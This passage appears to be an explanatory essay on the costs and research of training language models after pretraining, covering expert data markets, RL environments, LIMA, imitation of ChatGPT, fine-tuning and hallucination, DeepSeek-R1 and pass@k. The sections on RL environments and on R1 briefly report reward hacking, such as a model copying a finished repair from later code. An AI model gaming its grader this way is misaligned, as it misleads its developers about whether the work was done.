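A dollar per answer now looks low beside the hourly rates advertised for AI training work. At the top of the market, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The job board AITraining.jobs, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December. Rates can vary widely within one field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 at one platform and $24 at another for law, medicine and finance. These are advertised rates, and AI companies also pay the platforms' margins.

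The experts' output has changed too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, follows a copywriter who joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells expert data. Several hundred people were inventing questions that users might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. A three-hour task at $50 an hour would cost $150 in wages alone.

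Such a list of criteria is called a rubric, and a model can use it to grade other answers. Rubrics extend RL to work such as financial analysis or advertising copy, whose quality no program can check. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars in total paying professionals to write these criteria. In the copywriter's project, the expert still wrote a demonstration in addition to the rubric.

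For agents, developers also buy RL environments. An environment is the setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website, and each task in it combines an instruction with a grader that scores the outcome. Barber and Denain, writing in early 2026 for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute, gathered prices from 18 people at AI companies and suppliers:

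| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simpler website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier, per quarter | often six or seven figures |

A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Barber and Denain also cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is a large sum for data but small compared with spending on computing. They put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at about $19 billion.

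The balance between data and computing costs has therefore shifted since the experiments with small models. Raghavendra and colleagues needed about an hour on a graphics processor, rented for $1.75, to fine-tune on 10,000 examples, so annotation was nearly the whole cost. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a single RL task will soon use $480 of computing in a training run, assuming 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Over five runs, that makes $2,400, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize has an interest in persuading developers to pay for better tasks, and the result depends heavily on the token price. At a tenth of that price, the computing for five runs would cost $240, about as much as a cheap task. A developer who saved $100 by buying a task that teaches the model nothing would still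 waste more than that on computing.

### Where the bottleneck went

On this evidence, RL mostly moves the data bottleneck rather than removing it. It still saves money, because a developer can reuse a grader. In Mechanize's example, one grader scores 64 rollouts in each of five runs, or 320 answers. If the task costs $2,000, that is about $6 per scored answer, and later answers can come from a better model than earlier ones.

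But somebody has to supply the checks, and they exist for only some kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public benchmarks with a standard list of 18,797 tasks that American workers perform. The benchmarks cover 924 of the tasks, or 5%. This is a rough guide, since Mercor sells data to fill such gaps and its map leaves out the private graders that AI companies use. It still suggests that the supply is uneven, since computing occupations are mostly covered but only 12 of 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner are.

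A check also has to be sound. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model that has to repair a program may find the finished repair in a later version of the code. One founder said that it takes many rounds of revision to rule this out. The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because GRPO learns nothing when all rollouts get the same score. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible. The developer can find out by having another annotator try to solve it without seeing the answer, but this again means paying an expert to do the task.

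Several of the old difficulties with demonstrations also arise in this market. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. Another interviewee asked how a company can be sure that its contractors are not just having a language model do the work. Automation may lower the price. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system called AutoEnv, in which coding agents write environments for an average of about $4 each. That is far less than $20,000 for a website, but the quality may differ. A researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain complained that many website copies are hastily generated, full of bugs and useless for training.

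Developers also use environments to make SFT demonstrations by rejection sampling. One interviewee said that SFT had been growing, particularly for tool use. SFT can learn from a single good run, whereas RL needs several runs of differing quality and a grader that can reliably tell them apart. Demonstrations are cheaper to buy when good runs are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not.

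## LIMA and the imitation of ChatGPT: what more examples add

If one good demonstration can cost more than a hundred dollars, the number a developer needs matters a great deal. In May 2023, a team led by Meta turned a base model into a fairly good assistant with only a thousand demonstrations. In the same month, researchers at Berkeley trained models on up to 150 million tokens from ChatGPT. The extra data made the models sound more like ChatGPT but did not make them better informed.

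### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a version of Meta's base model LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, using plain SFT and no RL. The 1,000 demonstrations came from these sources:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 |
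| Stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks | 50 |

LIMA aimed for varied prompts but answers in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. On Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers, the researchers took the top answer to a question if it had a score of at least 10. They excluded answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They also wrote 200 answers themselves, keeping to a uniform tone.

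Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or found the two equally good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples.

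LIMA's training data contained only single-turn examples, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46. They concluded that the model had acquired most of its conversational ability in pretraining, since 30 dialogues could hardly teach it to converse from nothing. A small number of examples worked less well for safety. With 13 demonstrations of how to handle harmful requests in its training data, LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

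Zhou and colleagues call their explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning the training that follows, teaches "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If they are right, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

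To find out which features of the data mattered, LIMA trained a smaller LLaMA on different datasets and used ChatGPT to grade the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange data also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, though the two sites differ in other ways too. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no difference to the grade. This last result is the most surprising, but it depends on whether ChatGPT's grades would have reflected an improvement.

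### Imitating ChatGPT

By spring 2023, many developers believed they could catch up with ChatGPT cheaply by training an open model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on increasing amounts of this data.

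The first results impressed the researchers, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the imitation model's answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But these ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added data, and scores on tests of knowledge and programming stayed flat or fell. This happened on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, where ChatGPT scored 31.

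| Base model | Before SFT | After SFT on general conversations | After SFT on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The last column comes from fine-tuning on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. SFT on a narrow task therefore brought the models much closer to ChatGPT on that task. Some of the gains and losses may be due to format, because the test counts only exact matches, so a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name.

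Raters were impressed because the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the model trained on 150 million tokens 81% of the time, and a second sample from ChatGPT 83% of the time. After only 20 million tokens, 99% of answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57%. Asked how two RL algorithms differ, the best imitation model produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong, which a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice.

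A larger base model helped more than additional imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA, and that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could not make up the difference. Their argument agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but their results weaken the evidence for it, because most of Zhou and colleagues' evidence is the kind of rating that the imitation models did well on.

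### Tasks with right answers

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), measures accuracy instead. Raghavendra, who also led the later experiments on dividing an annotation budget, and his co-authors fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need two facts in succession. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

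P ∝ D^(1/b)

with a constant b for each model and task. Under such a power law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be 1.15, and a doubling would take a model from 40% to 46%. The relationship has to break down eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it held up to the largest sets they tried, which had thousands of examples.

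Sorting the wrong answers by type of mistake showed that most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples. LIMA's result is what we would expect if a thousand examples are plenty for learning style and the test mostly measures style.

A direct comparison supports this. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o then judged their answers to new problems, using the instructions from the LIMA study:

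| Trained on | Correct answers | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

These figures imply that the judge often preferred a wrong answer to a right one. It chose the LIMA-trained model on 84.4% of problems, so on at least 30.9% of all problems it chose that model even though the other was correct. The LIMA-trained model was also correct on at most 14.7% of all problems, so the judge picked a wrong answer over a correct one on at least 16%. The judge did better on the two-fact questions, where it usually preferred the more accurate model.

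This refutes the idea that a small set of examples is enough for every task. It may not refute the rest of the hypothesis, because Raghavendra and colleagues leave open whether the models became better at reasoning or learned to apply an ability they already had. Pretraining also remained decisive, since the better base model for a task was still better after any amount of fine-tuning.

### Competition mathematics from a thousand examples

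In early 2025, two projects got large improvements from small datasets on a much harder task, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong secondary-school students. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. SFT on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. SFT on all 59,029 gave 53.3% and needed 394 processor-hours instead of 7. The two scores differ by one problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 in favour of the large one. The small set therefore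 produced a large gain with little computation, but the experiment cannot show that the other 58,000 examples were useless.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817 examples to reach 57.1%, from a starting score they measured at 16.5%. (Scores on 30 problems vary a good deal with the method of testing.) SFT on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection with less carefully selected solutions, lowered the same starting model's score to 6.5%. The LIMO model also improved on tests unlike its training data, including mathematics in Chinese and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where its score rose from 48.0% to 66.7%.

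Ye and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size and design but with weaker pretraining data on mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. This is good evidence that the effect of the examples depends on what the model has already learned, although the two models' training after pretraining may also have differed.

For the same reason, "a thousand examples" understates the training involved. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already follow instructions before either project began. LIMO's 817 problems were filtered from tens of millions in repeated rounds using strong reasoning models, and some of the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through large-scale RL. More data may still help. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a score of 72.6% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000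 examples. Careful selection can also benefit RL. In *LIMR* (2025), RL on 1,389 selected problems did at least as well as RL on the full set of 8,523.

### What counts as superficial

After this training, the models write long chains of thought in which they check their own steps. This is a format, but it also raises their AIME scores by 20 to 40 points. Whether the result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis therefore depends on how format is distinguished from capability, which the hypothesis's original wording does not specify.

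Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that avoids both words. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain training examples, a small set of changes to the weights, or just a prompt. Without a model, a program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably be very long. On this reading, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model allows a short program to solve many such tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. The researchers found that 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks.

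The definition measures only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A developer might need 10,000 demonstrations to discover an adjustment that fits into a few kilobytes, so accuracy can keep rising with more data even if the hypothesis holds. Post-training still makes a large difference under this definition. With pretrained models, the best scores often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training the same scores needed programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

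Experiments on models' internal states also produce mixed evidence. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training. From the middle of the network onward, swapping the internal states that represent a text between the two versions did not change the model's judgement of that text. This supports the hypothesis as it applies to the representation of text. But post-training had changed early layers and the way the model used the text to answer a question, which affected the quality of its judgements as well as their format.

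*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT can add behaviour a model would not have produced unaided, if the demonstrations are good enough. RL may only amplify what is already there. Whether training brings out an ability or creates one therefore does not depend simply on which of the two methods is used.

### Facts that the model does not know

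Facts are the clearest example of what demonstrations can contain and a base model can lack. Suppose a demonstration answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", and nothing in the model's pretraining connects the two names. SFT still raises the probability of that answer. The model may then learn to answer other questions with a plausible county, whether or not it has any basis for it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others had suggested this by 2023, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers might do better not to imitate a more knowledgeable model.

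Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put the idea to a test. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) They first had to establish which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded the answer built from the most probable tokens and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question, and sorted the facts into four groups:

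- Highly known (24%): the most probable answer is right every time.
- Maybe known (23%): the most probable answer is right for some sets of examples.
- Weakly known (17%): the most probable answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers are wrong.

They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on other questions, which it had to answer from its pretraining. With half the facts unknown, accuracy on these questions peaked at 43.0%. At that point the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, which took it much longer. After 50 passes over the data, the model reproduced every example, but its accuracy on the test questions had dropped to 38.8%.

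A simple formula describes the results across all the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown examples. When the model learns the unknown half of a dataset, u rises from 0 to 0.5 and the formula predicts a loss of 4.15 points, close to the 4.2 observed. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

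Stopping early or removing the unknown examples prevented most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers in the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions instead of 57%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%.

These experiments used one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and found a larger effect. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed near 96%.

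Their explanation differs from Schulman's, however. New facts seem to interfere mainly with stored facts about similar names. Kaplan and colleagues invented some places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. Training on facts about the realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, and more such facts caused more forgetting. Even a million facts about the code-named places did almost no harm. If SFT on unknown facts taught a general habit of guessing, it should not matter what the facts were about. Models may still learn to guess as well, because the experiment only counted questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, and guessing would do most of its harm on questions it couldn't answer.

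The mix of new and known facts in the training data matters, as well as the number of new ones. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies. When every example of one type of fact, such as each person's university, was new to the model, even a small number of examples caused serious hallucination. Keeping some known examples of the same type reduced this, as did adding a small amount of known material near the end of training.

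SFT can still add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained a model on 100 news events from after its pretraining, and it could then answer up to 81 of the direct questions it had trained on. When a question required combining the event with another fact, it got 55 right, compared with 71 when the event was put in the prompt instead. Developers may therefore do better to supply new information in a document than to train on demonstrations of it.

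### What "quality" can mean

Researchers often attribute the success of small datasets to quality, but their experiments let us explain it more precisely by the data's correctness, variety, consistency and fit with the model.

Correctness matters less for chains of thought than for answers to factual questions. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 dataset were right, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the others because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. A week later they replaced all the solutions with ones by DeepSeek-R1, of which 63.0% were right, and the trained model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The extra correct answers probably do not account for the whole gain, since the new chains of thought also differed in other ways. The answer to a factual question may be a single name, and if it is wrong, the example contains no reasoning to learn from.

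Varied prompts helped LIMA, but variety is not enough. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 questions evenly across subjects and ignored difficulty, the model scored 26.7% on AIME, the same as before training. A random selection gave 36.7%. Ye and colleagues found that training on 500 past AIME problems gave a score 16 percentage points higher than training on 500 easy ones. Part of that advantage may come from training on problems like those in the test, but the harder set also gave the best score on another mathematics benchmark.

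There is less direct evidence on consistency. The filters that improved LIMA's data removed both poor answers and unusual styles, so their effects can't be separated. Ye and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of an answer's form. They collected solutions to the same 500 problems and sorted them into five grades by how well each solution was organised, explained and checked. The model trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than the one trained on the worst. ChatGPT's answers were also consistent in style, but the models trained to imitate them learned the style without the substance.

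A dataset also has to match the model's existing knowledge, though the closest match is not always best. Gekhman and colleagues got a test accuracy of 43.6% from training only on facts the model recalled some of the time, and 40.5% from training only on facts it recalled reliably. Training on the less reliably recalled facts apparently helped the model recall others like them.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured fit in ordinary instruction data. They broke each demonstration into separate claims, turned each claim into five questions, and sampled two answers per question from the base model. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed. Another model then rewrote the demonstrations without the rest. The effect on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen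 model that had to write 500 short biographies was large:

| | Original demonstrations | Rewritten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

These figures imply that the number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while the number of supported claims fell by half. Most refusals concerned people about whom the original model had made things up. A developer who wants this kind of fit has to measure it again for each new base model, because the new model may be unable to recall a claim that the previous one could.

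## DeepSeek-R1: rewards for the large model, demonstrations for the small ones

Some of the demonstrations behind the strong mathematics results of early 2025 came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released that January. DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating SFT and RL. It also trained R1-Zero with RL alone and several smaller models with SFT alone, so its results allow an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the project, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature that September, gives a revised account.

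### R1-Zero: RL without demonstrations

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. The team skipped SFT because it suspected that human ways of solving problems would restrict what the model tried. A short template told the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

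- Accuracy: the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known result, or a program passes its tests.
- Format: the reasoning stands inside its tags.

The team had seen models learn to exploit reward models in long RL runs, so it did not use a reward model for these problems. The content of the reasoning therefore affected the reward only through the final answer.

For each update, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the answers to the same question. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took the most common of several answers. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternative approaches. Some of the improvement came from doubling the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates,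 when both accuracy and length jumped.

R1-Zero's RL stage used no demonstrations, but its base model had already been trained on plenty of worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, the team ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After RL, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. RL can evidently produce a large gain without reasoning traces from other models, although this much smaller model scored far below R1-Zero.

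R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. After the reasoning, the model gave the result with no explanation. It succeeded on only 46.6% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The reward did not depend on any of these qualities, so RL did nothing to improve them.

### The stages of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to keep the reasoning and repair the writing:

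1. **Cold start.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and the team kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational first-person style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The team then ran SFT on these demonstrations.
2. **RL on reasoning problems.** The reward now included the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. This made the text more readable and slightly lowered performance.
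3. **A larger round of SFT.** By rejection sampling from the second-stage model, the team collected about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and other work.
4. **RL on a broader mixture.** Rules scored the reasoning problems, and reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The team used the reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use led to reward hacking.

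Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. In the table, GPQA is the set of difficult science questions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of another model.

| | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL | Second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
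| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the cold start, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of demonstrations. The first RL stage recovered most of the lost points and hardly changed the IFEval score. The AlpacaEval score rose most in the last stage, which was the first to use reward models for general answers. Each stage mainly improved the abilities that its examples or rewards covered.

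R1-Zero remained ahead of R1 on GPQA and on a Chinese mathematics competition, where it scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. The demonstrations therefore seem to have contributed more to readability and breadth than to reasoning. However, R1-Zero's longer answers in training may explain part of its lead.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that SFT can hold back reasoning, since human-written solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a model could learn from. The drop after cold start is weak evidence for this. The cold-start demonstrations were R1-Zero's own solutions in a different style, and the team reports no run that started from an equally large set of human solutions.

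### Imitating R1 with a smaller model

DeepSeek next fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the examples from R1's third stage, using SFT without RL. The dataset had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens. That is almost 30 times as much text as the largest set in the failed attempt to imitate ChatGPT.

To find out whether a smaller model could learn as much by itself, the team also ran RL on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 updates, using mathematics, programming and science problems. The imitator did better on every test:

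| Model with 32 billion parameters | RL on its own answers | SFT on R1's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

This is consistent with RL's advantage, because RL produced the demonstrations. The large model had found its way of reasoning by trial and error, a verifier had removed the wrong solutions, and the smaller model then learned to reproduce the rest token by token. RL on the smaller model could only reinforce solutions that this model happened to write. When DeepSeek tried this early on with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, it saw no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

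The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Imitation took little compute for the 32-billion-parameter model because DeepSeek had already used RL to train a model with 20 times as many parameters. A developer without access to such a teacher can't use the same method.

A useful control would have been SFT on the same number of correct solutions from a large model that had not been through RL. Without it, we cannot separate the effect of the teacher's RL from the effect of its size. The RL probably mattered a good deal, since the teacher's base model solved only 15.6% of AIME problems and so could have supplied few good solutions to the hardest ones.

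### Whether RL adds abilities: the pass@k argument

If R1's demonstrations came from RL, it matters whether RL had created the ability to write them or had only made an existing ability reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this with a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has

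pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. The averages are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 63.6% | 50.0% |
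| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

RL has tripled the score for a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found curves of this kind in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128. In one of their own runs, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's examples beat its base model at every k, so demonstrations from a stronger model had widened the range of problems it could solve.

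Sampling from the RL model with more randomness did not close the gap, so reduced variety is only part of the cause. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. The penalty is small when the model stops producing answers it used to give, so we would not expect it to preserve those answers well, but this does not explain why they became even rarer.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found a similar imbalance in other RL-trained models. With a fixed number of samples, more questions went from solved to unsolved than the other way round.

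Lucky guesses could account for some of the base model's correct answers on AIME, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would get 64% of them within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge. Guessing also doesn't explain the programming results, because a random program would not pass the tests.

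It is less clear that these results reveal a limit of RL. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so any limit would depend on how unlikely a solution can be before RL fails to find it. A high pass@256 is also of little use to someone who cannot check 256 answers. For that person, a model that solves a problem half the time has a practical ability that a model that solves it once in 200 attempts does not.

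### Longer runs and partial credit

Later experiments used problems that the base model almost never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted puzzles from a Flash game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. These 12,800 failures imply a success rate below about one in 4,000.

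Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every rollout got a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed. This helped at first, but after about 100 updates the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program. They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates before shooting up to nearly 100%. If they had stopped 400 updates after the switch, they would have concluded that RL could not teach the task.

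This success did not need a demonstration, but it did need tests that gave partial credit, which provides more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. In a related task, simulating bouncing balls, models could handle harder cases and combine trained skills, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar, which let them follow each step. One rule might replace "dff" with "b", and the task was to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. For the harder strings, applying the rules one at a time took more than 256 tokens, so the model had to merge several steps into one, although its pretraining data contained no merged steps.

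Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It first improved at single steps, and merged steps overtook single steps only after about 12,500 iterations. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 iterations. The two kinds of run are hardly comparable, but the difference suggests that short runs may miss late gains.

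By making each step more reliable, RL can reach solutions that the base model almost never samples. For example, if a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate of each step to 80%, and the model would then get the whole solution right 33% of the time.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with rejection sampling followed by SFT, using the same prompts and each model's own answers. SFT improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. In this task, then, training on a model's own answers does not fully explain the advantage of RL.

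Their explanation is that GRPO also learns from failures. For example, a prompt might have three correct rollouts, each with an advantage of +1.29, and five wrong ones, each with an advantage of −0.77. If an invalid shortcut appears in one of the correct rollouts and four of the wrong ones, the advantages of those five rollouts sum to 1.29 − 4 × 0.77, or about −1.8, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. SFT with rejection sampling trains the model to copy the shortcut along with the rest of the correct rollout. The model trained this way did produce many more invalid steps.

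The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, when simplifying logical circuits. After RL, 16 attempts were enough for the model to find short solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before.

### Combining old skills

The evidence is less consistent on whether RL teaches a model to combine skills it has only practised separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RL on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can learn through RL to combine known functions, which it counts as a new skill.

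*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts when SFT had included two-part problems, but brought no improvement when SFT had covered only the separate parts. A model may need to see at least a few combinations before RL can build on them, though the results of Yuan and colleagues suggest this isn't always so.

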